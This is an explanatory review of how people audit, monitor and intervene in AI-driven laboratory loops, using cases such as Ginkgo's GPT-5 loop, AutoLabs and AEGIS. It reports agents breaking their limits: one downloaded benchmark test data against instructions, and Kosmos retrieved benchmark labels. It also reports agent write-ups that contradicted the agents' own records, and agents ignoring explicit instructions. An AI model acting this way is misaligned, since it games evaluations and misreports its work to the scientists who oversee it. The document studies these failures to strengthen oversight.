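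Both ratios are fragile because the code group found only one planted error. If it had found one more, the ratios would have been about seven and four and a half. The abstract calls the planted errors that people found "valid errors", but a reported problem that matched no planted error could still have been a real mistake in the agent's paper. On average, each person in the audit group found only about a tenth of the 36 errors.

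The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the audit agent, because the audit group had the checkpoints too. It also doesn't compare the audit agent with the most likely alternative, a reviewer using an ordinary coding assistant, because the code group had no AI help.

In a study of reproducibility in quantitative social science, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) had a much less favourable result: they found no immediate advantage in giving human reviewers a general-purpose language model. AI working autonomously had a reproduction rate of 37%, which they suggest could be useful when there is too much work for people to review. Their result is a reason not to assume that any AI assistant will improve a review, though it doesn't contradict the DiscoveryAgent experiment, which used a specialised tool on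 an agent's detailed records.

The audit agent could also be wrong. In one session, it reported a numerical error, and the participant pointed to a figure in the paper that supported the original number. The agent then acknowledged that it had confused two quantities and withdrew the claim. A reviewer who had trusted it would have reported an error that the paper did not contain.

### Tracing and undoing a download

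An audit also found that the agent in the autonomous protein project had downloaded some of the test data, despite instructions to avoid it. This is a serious problem because a model built with the test answers can score well without being able to predict anything new.

An audit agent found that the project was using stored predictions, traced them to the download and identified the round in which it happened. Queen and colleagues restored the project to its state at the end of round 5 and reran it from round 6. They blocked known sources of the benchmark's results and restricted the agent's access to files outside its workspace. The autonomous run's score of 0.531 comes from this repaired project.

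With the checkpoints, the researchers didn't have to discard the first five rounds or guess which later results the download had affected. They could restart cleanly because the project was entirely computational, whereas a laboratory can't restore a used sample. Kosmos had the same problem on this task, retrieving benchmark labels and scores from the internet, and Queen and colleagues excluded its result.

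Later audits found no further access to the test data in either the repaired run or the steered one. But an audit agent can only search what the system recorded, so it could miss an unrecorded download or test answers that a language model had memorised during training.

### Accurate reports of mistaken science

The altered claims and the planted errors in the paper were misreporting, in which the written account contradicts the agent's own records. An auditor with a good trace can catch these errors by comparing the account with the records. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) gives a checklist that includes matching parameters to the code and experimental values to the raw results, and confirming that cited papers support the claims attributed to them.

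A mistaken scientific assumption can pass all these checks, because the paper, code and logs may still be consistent with one another. For example, an auditor could confirm every measurement in the Robin project without learning whether the bead test was a good model of the disease. Shen and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their auditing system, which tests whether a project is consistent but not whether its design or conclusions are sound.

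DiscoveryAgent made such a mistake in the genetics project when it tried to identify paralogs, which are genes that arose when an ancestral gene was duplicated. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so it treated all genes beginning with "CD" as one family. But genes can share a prefix without being related, and the error undermined that round's conclusion. An audit after the run showed how the agent had formed the groups. The code had done what the agent intended, so recognising that the method was wrong required knowledge of biology.

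An assumption is harder still to find when the agent never considered an alternative. One conclusion of the same project was that "relay genes", which are influenced by many genes and influence many others in turn, were especially likely to be suitable drug targets. When the researchers later checked this with audit agents, they adjusted for the fact that some genes have been studied much more thoroughly than others. Most of the association then weakened, and only the link with small-molecule drugs held up. The original trace contained no failed test or contradictory result that pointed to this problem, because the agent had never run the analysis that would have exposed it.

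## How does a closed experimental loop change where people can intervene?

In the Robin and Co-Scientist projects, people ran every assay, so a scientist handled each of the agent's ideas before any result came back. A closed loop removes that step, so nobody has to look at a design or its results unless the laboratory arranges a review.

OpenAI's GPT-5 worked in such a loop for six months at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with an automated laboratory in Boston. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues gave it the goal of making a protein more cheaply by cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without living cells. The technique combines lysate (the contents of broken-open bacteria) with DNA that encodes the protein, plus salts, sugars, amino acids and other ingredients. The best mixture made a glowing test protein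 for $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the best previously published recipe.

### Once round the loop

The project had six steps, numbered 0 to 5. In step 0, GPT-5 designed mixtures without any earlier results. After that, each step followed the same cycle:

1. GPT-5 designed plates with 384 small wells. A plate held 78 mixtures in four copies each, along with controls and known amounts of the protein for calibration.
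2. Software checked each design against a schema, a set of machine-readable rules for what a valid design must contain.
3. Other software turned the design into instructions for Ginkgo's machines, which dispensed the liquids, usually incubated the plate for 20 hours and measured how brightly each well glowed.
4. The protein yields went back to GPT-5 as a data file.
5. GPT-5 analysed the data, wrote a laboratory notebook entry and designed the next plates.

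People prepared the reagents and loaded and unloaded the machines. They didn't have to approve individual designs, because the schema did much of the checking that a technician would otherwise do. It checked the plate layout, the number of controls and replicates, and whether each reagent was in stock and within its permitted volume.

The schema also limited what GPT-5 could choose. Each reaction had a volume of 20 microlitres. A standard buffer took up 2, the DNA 2 and the lysate 5, so GPT-5 could fill only the remaining 11. The sample design in Ginkgo Bioworks' *Ginkgo and OpenAI Cell Free Protein Synthesis (CFPS) automation interface* lists 17 ingredients, including water, whose volumes add up to 11 microlitres.

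Some of GPT-5's designs failed the check, so the researchers generated twice as many as they needed. Two flawed plates still reached the machines. In one, GPT-5 had tried to reduce the standard buffer to make room for other ingredients, and the reactions ended up larger than 20 microlitres. The researchers then changed the schema to prevent this error in all later designs. In the other, GPT-5's code converted nanolitres to microlitres incorrectly, and every well received only glucose and ribose from its list of ingredients. The machines could carry out this design, but it couldn't make any protein.

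Smith and colleagues point out that less than 1% of the plates (two of 480) had fundamental flaws. However, they found both after the experiments had run, and their count would not include a plate of valid but unpromising mixtures.

### Approving reactions, plates or rounds

The published accounts disagree about the scale of the project. The paper's results section gives 480 plates and 29,527 different mixtures, but its discussion section and OpenAI's February announcement, *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), give 580 plates and more than 36,000 mixtures. Neither document explains the difference. The extra 100 plates would have held about 65 different mixtures each, close to the average of 62 for the other 480, so they were probably ordinary screening plates and not small retests. Their data may never have gone back to GPT-5, since several of the paper's counts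 cover only plates with returned data. The smaller total also doesn't match the mixtures listed for the six steps, which add up to 28,008.

By any of these counts, the loop ran far too many reactions for a person to consider each one. The table compares three ways a laboratory could have required approval, using the smaller totals.

| Unit of approval | Decisions needed | What each decision covers | Problem a reviewer might catch |
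|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction mixture | 29,527 | One mixture, usually in four wells | An ingredient at an implausible dose |
| Plate | 480 | 78 mixtures | A plate with only glucose and ribose |
| Round | 6 | 32 to 146 plates | Noisy measurements or a poor strategy |

Approving every mixture would have taken a scientist about 490 hours at one minute each. Approving each plate would have been feasible, because the laboratory averaged only about four a day even in the last two months, when it worked fastest. But at 15 minutes per plate, the reviews would have taken 120 hours and prevented at most two known failures. Spending at least 60 hours to prevent each failure is hard to justify when a bad plate usually wastes some reagents and a day in an incubator. That would change if a bad design could injure someone or use up a patient's only tissue sample.

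Choosing experiments takes people even longer than approving them. *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment* (Yeow, Xiao and colleagues) compared a team of chemists with a language model in July 2026. According to a summary in *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026), the chemists spent 34.7 person-hours on reasoning for 160 experiments, while the model spent about one hour and ran experiments twice as fast. At the chemists' rate, choosing 29,527 mixtures would take about 6,400 hours, or three years of full-time work.

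The chemists explored a wider range of mixtures and found a catalyst that was more active on average than those from two runs by the model. The model also made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught. A laboratory that stops choosing individual experiments therefore needs another way to find these errors, such as reading a sample of the agent's reasoning after each round.

Approving each round may also conflict with how a model works best. *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?* (Cissé, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model working without another optimiser did best when it proposed one experiment at a time. A person who approved every round would then be approving every experiment. Ginkgo's plates avoid this by testing dozens of mixtures at once, but GPT-5 had to commit to all of them before any of their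 results came back.

### What people changed between rounds

The paper's abstract describes human intervention as "largely limited to" preparing, loading and unloading materials. That fairly describes the work during a run, but people also changed the loop itself throughout the project.

| Step | Plates | Mixtures | What people changed during the step or just before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | Diluted or reformulated several reagent stocks |
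| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Asked GPT-5 to rank the new reagents it had suggested |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Began adding suggested reagents to the menu |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Gave GPT-5 internet access, software tools, a key paper and more data; changed the DNA template and lysate; stopped scoring designs |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Kept much the same approach |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Graded GPT-5's reasoning against a rubric written by experts |

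The first change began with a problem recorded in GPT-5's notebook. Copies of the same mixture gave very different yields, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) above 40%. Four copies that yielded 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 grams per litre would vary by about that much. With so much variation, a good mixture can easily look worse than a poor one.

GPT-5 could detect this problem but not fix it. Ginkgo's staff tested the stock solutions by hand, diluted some so that the machine could dispense them more accurately, and changed others to stop solids from forming. The median variation fell to 17%. Requiring approval for each plate would not have helped, because the designs were valid and the problem was in the liquids.

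GPT-5 also suggested more than 20 ingredients that weren't on its menu, and the researchers bought those they could find. Several ended up in the best mixtures, including some cheaper building blocks for RNA that GPT-5 had proposed before it saw the earlier record-holders' paper. This is some of the best evidence that the model contributed its own chemical knowledge. People still controlled the outcome, since most of the enzymes it requested weren't commercially available and were never tested.

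The largest improvement came in step 3, but the researchers can't credit it to GPT-5 alone because they changed many things at once. They gave the model internet access, a computer with data-analysis software, and the paper by Olsen and colleagues that described the $698 recipe. They sent it more information about each experiment, including dispensing errors and actual incubation times. They also switched to a different DNA design and improved how they prepared the lysate, either of which could have raised yields even if GPT-5 had proposed the same mixtures.

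OpenAI's announcement links the improvement to the computer, the web browser and the papers. It mentions only later, in a list of limitations, that protocol improvements needed human oversight. The paper is more careful and includes the DNA and lysate among the causes. To separate these causes, the researchers could have rerun the best mixtures from step 2 with the new DNA and lysate, so that any gain would have come from the materials. They could also have run GPT-5 with the new materials but without the tools or papers.

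A further test would check whether the model learned from its results at all. Möller and colleagues cite a study by Gupta and colleagues in which agents did about as well with shuffled experimental results as with real ones. Those agents apparently relied on what they had learned in training. GPT-5's designs improved over six steps, but without a similar control it is hard to know how much the experimental results contributed.

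In steps 0 to 2, the researchers tried to replace some human judgement with another language model, which scored and criticised each design in the role of a senior scientist. The best mixtures came from high-scoring and low-scoring designs alike, and costs kept falling in steps 3 and 4 without scoring. These results give little reason to think the artificial reviewer improved the choice of experiments, though the study didn't test this under controlled conditions.

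### How a measurement picked the winner

The $422 result came from outside the automated loop. The researchers retested some of the most promising mixtures in larger plates and, by hand, in 2-millilitre tubes. Reactions in tubes usually produce more protein, probably because they get more oxygen. The winning mixture made 3.04 grams per litre in a tube but only 0.29 in a 384-well plate. Among the six top mixtures in the paper, it had the lowest yield in the plates that GPT-5's loop used. If people hadn't added the tube test, they would probably have chosen another mixture.

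The cost per gram depends on both the price of the mixture and the amount of protein it makes:

$$\text{cost per gram} = \frac{\text{cost per litre}}{\text{grams per litre}}$$

The earlier recipe cost $1,676 per litre and made 2.4 grams per litre, or $698 per gram. The new one cost about $1,283 per litre and made 3.04 grams, or $422 per gram. The lower price per litre alone would have reduced the cost to about $535 per gram, and the higher yield alone would have reduced it to about $551, so the two changes contributed about equally.

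Human choices also contributed to the lower price. Lysate and DNA accounted for more than 90% of the cost of the earlier recipe, which used 30% lysate and about 8.7 nanomolar DNA. Ginkgo's standard protocol set these at 25% and 5 nanomolar, and all six top mixtures used those amounts. GPT-5 found combinations of the other ingredients that made more protein from less lysate and DNA.

The comparison with the earlier recipe is also indirect, because Smith and colleagues calculated that recipe's cost and yield from Olsen and colleagues' published figures instead of running both recipes side by side. Differences in lysate or laboratory technique could therefore explain part of the gap.

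### From choosing experiments to setting the terms

GPT-5 chose the mixtures in this project, but people decided what the loop should optimise, what the model could do, what the laboratory would measure and how many plates each step would run. In a fast loop, each of these decisions affects hundreds or thousands of experiments, so it has more influence than approving or rejecting a single design.

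The researchers set a low cost per gram of one test protein as the objective, and they got mixtures suited to that objective. When they tried one of the best mixtures on 12 other proteins, only six reached levels high enough to see with a standard laboratory stain. A scientist who wanted mixtures that work for a wide range of proteins would have needed to include several in the objective from the start.

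**Permitted actions.** GPT-5 designed mixtures within the schema, and Ginkgo's staff wrote all the machine protocols. This prevented the model from attempting many dangerous or impossible actions, but also from making improvements such as a better way to mix or incubate the reactions. In AutoLabs, by contrast, the agents write the protocols, which need checking before a robot acts.

**The stopping point.** Limiting how many experiments an agent can run can also change how it searches. After the trial on the chromatography machine in Toronto, Liu and colleagues replayed its data to the same agent, running on Claude Opus 5, under different limits. With a tight limit, the agent usually measured the best of the 28 wells on about its seventh attempt. When it could measure all 28, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best well on its 21st. They ran the 28-well version only once,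 so this may not be a reliable pattern. But it suggests that someone who relaxes a limit to be thorough should also tell the agent whether finding a good answer quickly still matters.

**Measurements.** A mistake in how the loop records its results can misdirect every later experiment. Möller and colleagues saw this happen with La Agente Óptima, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. The agent sets up and supervises Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that uses earlier results to predict which experiment will be most useful next. In one test, it searched for an ethanol-detergent mixture whose droplets would meet a surface at an angle of 65°, and an operator approved the experiments in small groups.

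The agent's program recorded every failed experiment as an angle of 180°, which is about as far from the target as possible. The first failure was a mixture with 60% ethanol, more than the equipment could prepare. For the next eight experiments, the optimiser avoided anything above 20% ethanol. Two later measurements failed at 30% to 36% ethanol, close to the best results so far, because a light had moved and the camera could no longer find the edge of the droplet. The program also recorded these as 180°, which steered the search away from that range.

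The operator had approved the experiments, but this did not prevent errors from a bad rule for recording their results. An experimentalist discovered that the measurement failure happened because the light had moved, but nobody told the agent. When the agent later reviewed the results, it recognised that a failed measurement should count as missing data. With the operator's approval, it started again with all 18 valid results and a rule to retry failures. The paper's abstract credits the agent with identifying and correcting the measurement failure, but the agent had corrected only the way the program handled failures.

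Letting AI choose experiments makes most sense when each test is cheap. Tests in biomedical research are often slow, expensive and hard to interpret. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) proposes that scientists in this field choose which experiments to pursue, while AI reviews the hypotheses against new results and records which hypothesis led to each result. If there are only a few experiments a month, a scientist has time to consider them all.

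### An adviser that calls people back

A loop's terms can become outdated during a run, and people who no longer look at every experiment may not notice. Polybot, a self-driving laboratory at Argonne National Laboratory, has an "AI adviser" that checks for this. Argonne's *"AI adviser" accelerates robotic design of advanced electronic materials* describes it as an algorithm that supervises the machine-learning algorithms choosing the experiments. By this description, it is a data-analysis tool, not a language model or an LLM agent.

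The researchers used it to study plastics that conduct both electrons and ions, which could be useful in wearable electronics. Polybot deposited each material, built transistors from it and measured how well they worked. Meanwhile, the adviser compared the algorithms' performance and showed scientists the trends on a live display.

When progress slows, the adviser points out what is limiting the search, and the scientists decide whether to change it. At one point, it found that each new round was bringing smaller improvements and suggested switching to another algorithm for choosing experiments. The scientists agreed, and performance improved significantly. The adviser also found that deposition speed had the greatest effect on performance, so the scientists widened the range of speeds Polybot could try, and performance rose again.

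Polybot finished the study in 64 experiments, out of more than 4,300 possible combinations of conditions. *"AI advisor" helps self-driving labs share control* (Dailing, December 2025) reported that the resulting materials performed 150% better than those made with the previous leading technique. That figure doesn't measure the adviser's value, because the older materials didn't come from the same robot running without one. A better test would start several identical searches and show people the adviser's prompts in only half of them.

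The prompts save people from watching constantly, but they depend on what the software measures. An adviser that checks for slowing progress could miss a loop that is improving steadily towards the wrong goal, such as a mixture that works only for one protein. The adviser also can't yet learn from the people it advises. Henry Chan, one of the lead researchers, told Dailing that the interaction was "mostly one-way", with the adviser providing information and people choosing whether to act on it.

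### Stepping in while the loop runs

Some simple loops need no intervention once they start. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) describes a machine that mixes dyes to match a target colour profile. The machine completed six campaigns of 48 experiments each, over more than 24 hours in total, without human help. A language model needed fewer experiments than Bayesian optimisation to match the target. Dye mixing is an easy case for autonomy, though, because the goal is fixed, the materials are cheap and a single instrument can check the result.

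People had more to do when La Agente Óptima ran a chemical reaction on equipment in Amsterdam. The operator sent the agent 69 messages during a campaign that lasted more than five days, and a technician had to certify the arrangement of the vials before any chemistry could begin. The operator first asked for a balance between a high yield and sparing use of materials and light, then decided to pursue yield alone. The agent could switch goals without starting over because all the valid results were still useful, and the best yield rose from 48.5% to 58.8% within three more experiments.

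The operator also questioned the first experiment's yield of exactly zero, which could mean that the reaction had failed or that the software had missed the product. At the operator's request, the agent examined the instrument's raw signal and found only background noise where the product should have appeared, so the zero was probably real. The next experiments continued during this check, which was convenient but carried some risk, because a faulty instrument would have affected them too.

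The agent guarded against that by setting up a monitor to halt the campaign after five consecutive experiments with no detectable product. Only two of the 23 valid experiments had zero yield, so the rule got little testing.

A campaign directed by people on the same equipment reached a higher yield, 70.9%, but used 50 experiments. By the time it had spent as much on materials as the agent's campaign, it had reached 63.9%. The agent's campaign cost 13% less overall, including the cost of running the models. With only one campaign on each side, and the agent's stopped earlier, the comparison can't establish which approach is better, but it does show how much the result depends on when somebody decides to stop.

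Other interventions require physical repairs, by hand or with a robot. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) reports on laboratories where machines run experiments around the clock. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of remote repairs. Operators used a camera and a 3D mouse to guide a robot arm as it finished an interrupted transfer, replaced a missing rack and picked up a dropped vial, all in simulated faults. They tended to work faster when the mouse had separate controls for moving and tilting the arm. The study was small and involved no language model, but it covers a kind of failure that better instructions to an agent can't fix.

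Google's VERID, a system that connects agents to a liquid-handling robot, keeps people involved before and during a run. 张 (2026) reports in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* that researchers still review the molecular sequences, check the experimental plans and supervise the robot. In a search for molecules that recognise the protein myoglobin, the system at first seemed to have found a better one. Added controls showed that the molecule didn't recognise myoglobin, and the system changed its design rules before the next round. Without those controls, the loop would have kept improving a false signal.

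Software can also refuse or defer routine requests without calling anyone. In the Toronto trial, the agent made 465 requests to its tools, and the software refused or deferred 12. These were duplicates or arrived when the instrument was busy or its queue was full, except for the injection that the agent requested before it had permission. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the system could respond to an unwanted result by pausing the campaign, calling a person and waiting for a decision.

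## What can be checked before a laboratory robot acts?

A laboratory robot carries out any valid instructions it receives, even for a badly planned experiment. Fixing mistakes in those instructions before the run avoids wasting chemicals. Ginkgo's schema screened GPT-5's mixtures at this stage, but people had written the machine protocols. If agents write the protocols too, there is much more to check.

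Writing instructions for a laboratory robot is slow work for people. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, a scientist who understands the experiment and an engineer who understands the robot can spend weeks agreeing on the steps, according to PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026). *AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of LLM agents that translates a scientist's experiment into steps for Big Kahuna, a robot that fills, caps, heats and stirs small vials.

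### From a request to a robot file

The chemist describes the experiment in ordinary language to a supervisor agent, which passes work to five others. A request goes through these stages:

1. One agent restates the experiment and asks about anything unclear, such as the concentration of a solution.
2. Another calculates the amounts, with four small programs for converting between moles, masses and volumes.
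3. A third assigns the chemicals to vials, and a fourth adds heating, stirring, capping and waiting.
4. A fifth writes the steps in a fixed format that gives the action, the plate and a value for each vial.
5. A language model reviews the steps and rewrites any that it judges faulty.
6. The user chooses hardware options for each step, such as the size of the pipette tip.
7. Rule-based code turns the steps into the robot's instruction file, and a person verifies the procedure before the run.

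The last conversion is reliable because ordinary code does most of it. The calculations are less reliable because the programs get properties such as density from a language model, so the inputs can be wrong even when the arithmetic is correct.

The agents' written instructions include the robot's limits, such as a maximum temperature of 180°C. Panapitiya and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee that the agents will obey them. In an interview for Rock-Torcivia's *Inside AutoLabs* (2026), Panapitiya said that the model tends to lose track of its instructions as a conversation grows. The team therefore divided the work among several agents, each of which starts a task with its own instructions.

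In the stage 5 self-checks, a language model decides whether a language model's work is correct. There are two versions. In guided checks, the model looks for one common type of error at a time, such as inconsistent units or the wrong plate. In the unguided check, it looks for any mistake in the whole protocol and repeats this until it finds nothing to change, up to five times.

### The right steps with the wrong dose

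One of the team's test experiments calls for 24 electrolyte solutions of 500 microlitres each. They contain a lithium salt, the solvent propylene carbonate, and between 0% and 1% of the additive ethylene carbonate. The robot adds the ethylene carbonate from a stock solution already diluted to 1% in propylene carbonate.

If $C$ is the percentage of additive wanted, the volume of stock to add is

$$V_{\text{stock}} = \frac{C}{1\%} \times 500\ \mu\text{L}$$

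The stock is 1% ethylene carbonate, so making 500 microlitres of a 0.4% solution takes 200 microlitres of stock and 300 of solvent. Agents running on GPT-4o treated the stock as pure ethylene carbonate, so their protocol would add 2 microlitres of stock to 498 of solvent. The mixture would contain only 0.02 microlitres of additive, a hundredth of the intended dose.

| Additive wanted | Correct stock + solvent (µL) | Stock + solvent if the agent assumes pure additive (µL) | Additive delivered |
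|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 100 + 400 | 1 + 499 | 0.002% |
| 0.4% | 200 + 300 | 2 + 498 | 0.004% |
| 0.6% | 300 + 200 | 3 + 497 | 0.006% |
| 0.8% | 400 + 100 | 4 + 496 | 0.008% |
| 1.0% | 500 + 0 | 5 + 495 | 0.010% |

The faulty protocol looks sensible. Every vial holds 500 microlitres, the dose rises in even steps, and the robot adds the chemicals in the right order. A chemist who saw the results might conclude that the additive has no effect.

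The agents' instructions already warned them not to use the pure chemical in the calculation when it comes as a diluted solution. These instructions appear in the supporting material to an earlier version of the paper, Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues' *AutoLabs* (2025). In another experiment, an agent made a similar mistake when it entered "ammonia" instead of "28% ammonia" into a calculation program and got the wrong concentration.

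### Scoring steps and amounts

Panapitiya and colleagues compared the agents' protocols with human-written reference protocols, using two main scores. The step score is F1, which Queen and colleagues also used for their auditor. Here it falls when the agent adds steps that aren't in the reference or leaves out steps that are. A step counts as a match if it has the same action and plate and nearly the same chemical or setting, even if the amount is wrong.

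The amount error, nRMSE (normalised root-mean-square error), compares the quantity of each chemical in each vial. If $x$ is the agent's quantity, $r$ is the reference quantity and $N$ is the number of pairs of chemicals and vials, then

$$\text{nRMSE} = \frac{\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum (x-r)^2}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}$$

Zero is a perfect result. The table shows how three invented faults in the electrolyte protocol would score if everything else were right.

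| Fault | F1 | nRMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes that the 1% stock is pure | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Leaves out all the lithium salts | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| Adds the solvent in five portions instead of one | 0.85 | 0.00 |

The stock error gets a perfect step score because every step is present. The other two faults get almost the same scores as each other, although one ruins the electrolytes and the other only wastes time. Omitting the salts barely changes the amount error because the formula pools milligrams of salt with much larger numbers of microlitres of liquid. A laboratory would need to check the individual errors before trusting a protocol with good scores.

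### Twenty versions of AutoLabs

The team tested 20 configurations on five experiments, with 10 runs of each. The configurations used one agent or several, with or without the calculation programs and self-checks. The agents ran on GPT-4o, the reasoning model o3-mini, or both. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so the scores don't show what current agents can do. Whenever an agent asked a question, it received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgment.

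The choice of model mattered most for the amounts. In the multi-agent setup, replacing GPT-4o with o3-mini in every agent cut the average amount error by 83%, to about 0.03. In the electrolyte experiment, the reduction was 89%, because o3-mini correctly accounted for the diluted stock. However, the average step score was higher when only the clarifying agent used o3-mini (0.86) than when all the agents did (0.80). The agents running on o3-mini often added water in several unnecessary steps, despite instructions not to.

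Panapitiya and colleagues report an F1 above 0.89 on "challenging multi-plate syntheses" in their abstract, but they ran two such experiments. The mixed-model version with calculation programs and guided checks scored 0.90 on one and 0.75 on the other, which also required timed transfers between plates.

Guided self-checks improved the steps, while unguided ones reduced the error in amounts by 37% for a single GPT-4o agent and by more than half for the other groups. The unguided checks always used o3-mini, so some of the benefit for the GPT-4o agents probably came from having a better model do the checking. Unguided checks also introduced more of the unnecessary water additions.

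Agents often left out settings that the request didn't mention. They omitted a final cooling step about half the time when it was in the reference protocol but not in the request, and hardly ever when the request specified it. Some apparent errors were matters of interpretation. One request was to heat the samples "overnight", which was 480 minutes in the reference protocol, so an agent that chose 12 hours would have been off by 240 minutes.

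The reference protocols also had faults. In one synthesis, the water volumes did not account for the space taken up by solid benzoic acid, of which a 2-millilitre sample contained as much as 651 milligrams. The agents' instructions required them to allow for the volume of every chemical except water, so an agent that followed them would have lost marks.

### No human, non-experts and an expert

The team then compared the automatic runs with runs in which people took part. Three data scientists and software engineers acted as non-experts. They answered AutoLabs' questions but were told not to correct its mistakes. One systems engineer who specialises in Big Kahuna acted as the expert and could answer questions and correct anything.

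On the simple and moderately difficult experiments, the non-experts' protocols were less accurate than those AutoLabs produced without human help. The expert's protocols were better than both on most experiments. Panapitiya and colleagues attribute the non-experts' lower accuracy to unclear answers. Even a good question can therefore make a protocol less accurate if the person doesn't know the answer, and a reply of "I don't know" may be more useful than a guess.

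This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of expertise, because only the expert was allowed to correct errors. It also had only four participants, all of whom co-wrote the paper, and the expert had designed the test experiments. A fairer test would let both outside chemists and non-experts correct errors.

In one experiment, AutoLabs left density out of its calculations and noted the omission in its output table. The expert had it recalculate the volumes, and thought a non-expert might have overlooked the note. In another experiment, the expert told it to add a solid before the liquids, and it fixed the order after one request.

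But the expert also missed errors, including stirring commands that had been left out and caps assigned to the wrong plate. The paper suggests that a person concentrating on the chemicals can easily overlook these details. It also lists an unneeded delay in the timed experiment as a missed error, although its case study says the expert noticed a delay that made the timers useless and had AutoLabs remove it.

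Heather Job, the systems engineer, told PNNL that experts can guide the overall strategy while the agent handles detailed implementation and validation. Rock-Torcivia also reports that results improved significantly with the expert's help. But the case for leaving the details to the agent is weak, because AutoLabs made the errors that the expert missed, and its self-checks did not remove them.

Loading a protocol into the robot's software doesn't show that the protocol is correct either. All five of the expert's protocols loaded and ran in simulation, and the team ran two of them on the real robot. *El Agente Gráfico* (2026), a paper on software for scientific agents, distinguishes a workflow's structural validity (it fits the required format) from its scientific validity (the evidence answers the research question). The electrolyte protocol with a hundredth of the additive could easily pass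 the format check.

### Checking a protocol against written rules

A list of rules for each kind of experiment can make a model's review more precise. *AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the Opentrons OT-2, a low-cost robot common in university laboratories. Before a run, a language model compares the protocol's code with 22 rules. One requires the robot to change pipette tips between a DNA sample and the control that should contain no DNA. Reusing a tip can contaminate the control without any error in the software.

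The researchers planted a bug in 13 of 24 protocols. All five models tested caught every planted bug, with or without the rules. The rules mainly reduced false alarms, from eight to two for GPT-4o and from three to one for Claude Opus 4. The models also found real tip-reuse bugs in two of the manufacturer's tutorial protocols, which the researchers had assumed were correct. Simple pattern-matching without a language model missed five of the 15 bugs.

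Every planted bug broke a rule on the list, so the test doesn't show how well the checker would find errors nobody had anticipated. But a laboratory can add a rule each time it finds a new kind of mistake. A rule that flags any heated plate without a stirring command could have caught one of the omissions AutoLabs' expert overlooked.

### Checking the robot's deck

A correct protocol can still fail if someone puts a plate in the wrong place. *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers* (Qiu, Kamrany and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a webcam and image-recognition software to compare the equipment on a robot's deck with the protocol. The system returns a result within seconds, but it can't stop the run, so the operator has to notice the warning.

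On a correctly prepared deck, 95.1% of the system's 348 identifications matched the protocol. Most of the 17 errors involved two similar metal blocks. This result indicates how often the system would raise a false alarm. The researchers have not yet measured how often it would catch a real mistake. The camera can't measure the volume of liquid in a plate or spot a single missing tip.

### Failures that begin after the check

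Some failures arise only after the check. *BioMARS* (2025), which describes a robotic system for biology, lists faults such as a pipette tip falling off while drawing up liquid. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (August 2026) adds contamination, sample mix-ups, gradual drift and silent failures. For example, a pump that slowly loses accuracy may deliver 180 microlitres while its log records 200. Reviewing the protocol could not reveal this error, because the instruction was correct.

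The August paper proposes that scientists set the goals and limits, instruments report evidence that software can check, and people verify the results and make the high-consequence decisions. The proposal is a roadmap, so its case depends on whether instruments can produce evidence good enough to reveal a silent failure.

Setty and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence, and it is mixed. The second part of their system uses a camera to compare the pipette's appearance with normal runs. In recorded tests, it detected 23 of 36 planted failures, such as dispensing only part of the liquid, but raised false alarms on six of 10 normal wells. It detected only one of six air bubbles.

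In live tests, a second model (Claude Opus 4.7) examined suspicious images before the system paused the robot. The table shows how many planted failures it caught in five runs of each kind.

| Planted failure | Second model sees only suspicious wells | Second model sees every well |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tip | 5 of 5 | Not tested separately |
| Partial dispensing, red dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partial dispensing, yellow dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
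| Partial dispensing, water | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The result for water is a serious limitation, since many laboratory liquids are colourless. The robot also took about 13 seconds to stop, which is too late to save the affected well but may protect the later ones. The system learns what is normal from the first six wells of each run, so it could treat a fault that was there from the start as normal. More expensive robots monitor pipetting with pressure sensors, which don't depend on the colour of the liquid.

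Requiring human approval doesn't solve this problem. In a 2026 interview with the biotechnology magazine GEN, Le Cong of Stanford University recommended telling agents that "any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval". This instruction could stop an agent from improvising, but it would never trigger a request for approval when a pipette is blocked, because a blockage isn't an action.

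Even when a failure produces an error message, the agent may misunderstand it. In a test at the drug company Genentech, R&D World reported, Claude mistook errors caused by bubbles for software failures. Its first response produced more foam, and human experts had to intervene. In August 2026, Anthropic released a preview of a standard for connecting agents to laboratory devices. The standard includes a file for the agent that lists each device's safety limits and what it can measure and change, according to iPhone in Canada's *Anthropic Lets AI Agents Run Lab Robots With a New Hardware Standard* (2026).

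*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a roadmap for research with AI agents, recommends checking high-consequence actions against independent measurements that the agent doesn't control. The measurement must be able to detect the particular error. Weighing the electrolyte vials would probably not expose the diluted-stock mistake, because each vial would still hold 500 microlitres of very similar liquid. Chemically analysing the vial meant to contain 1% additive would expose it, and the laboratory could do this before using the other 23 vials.

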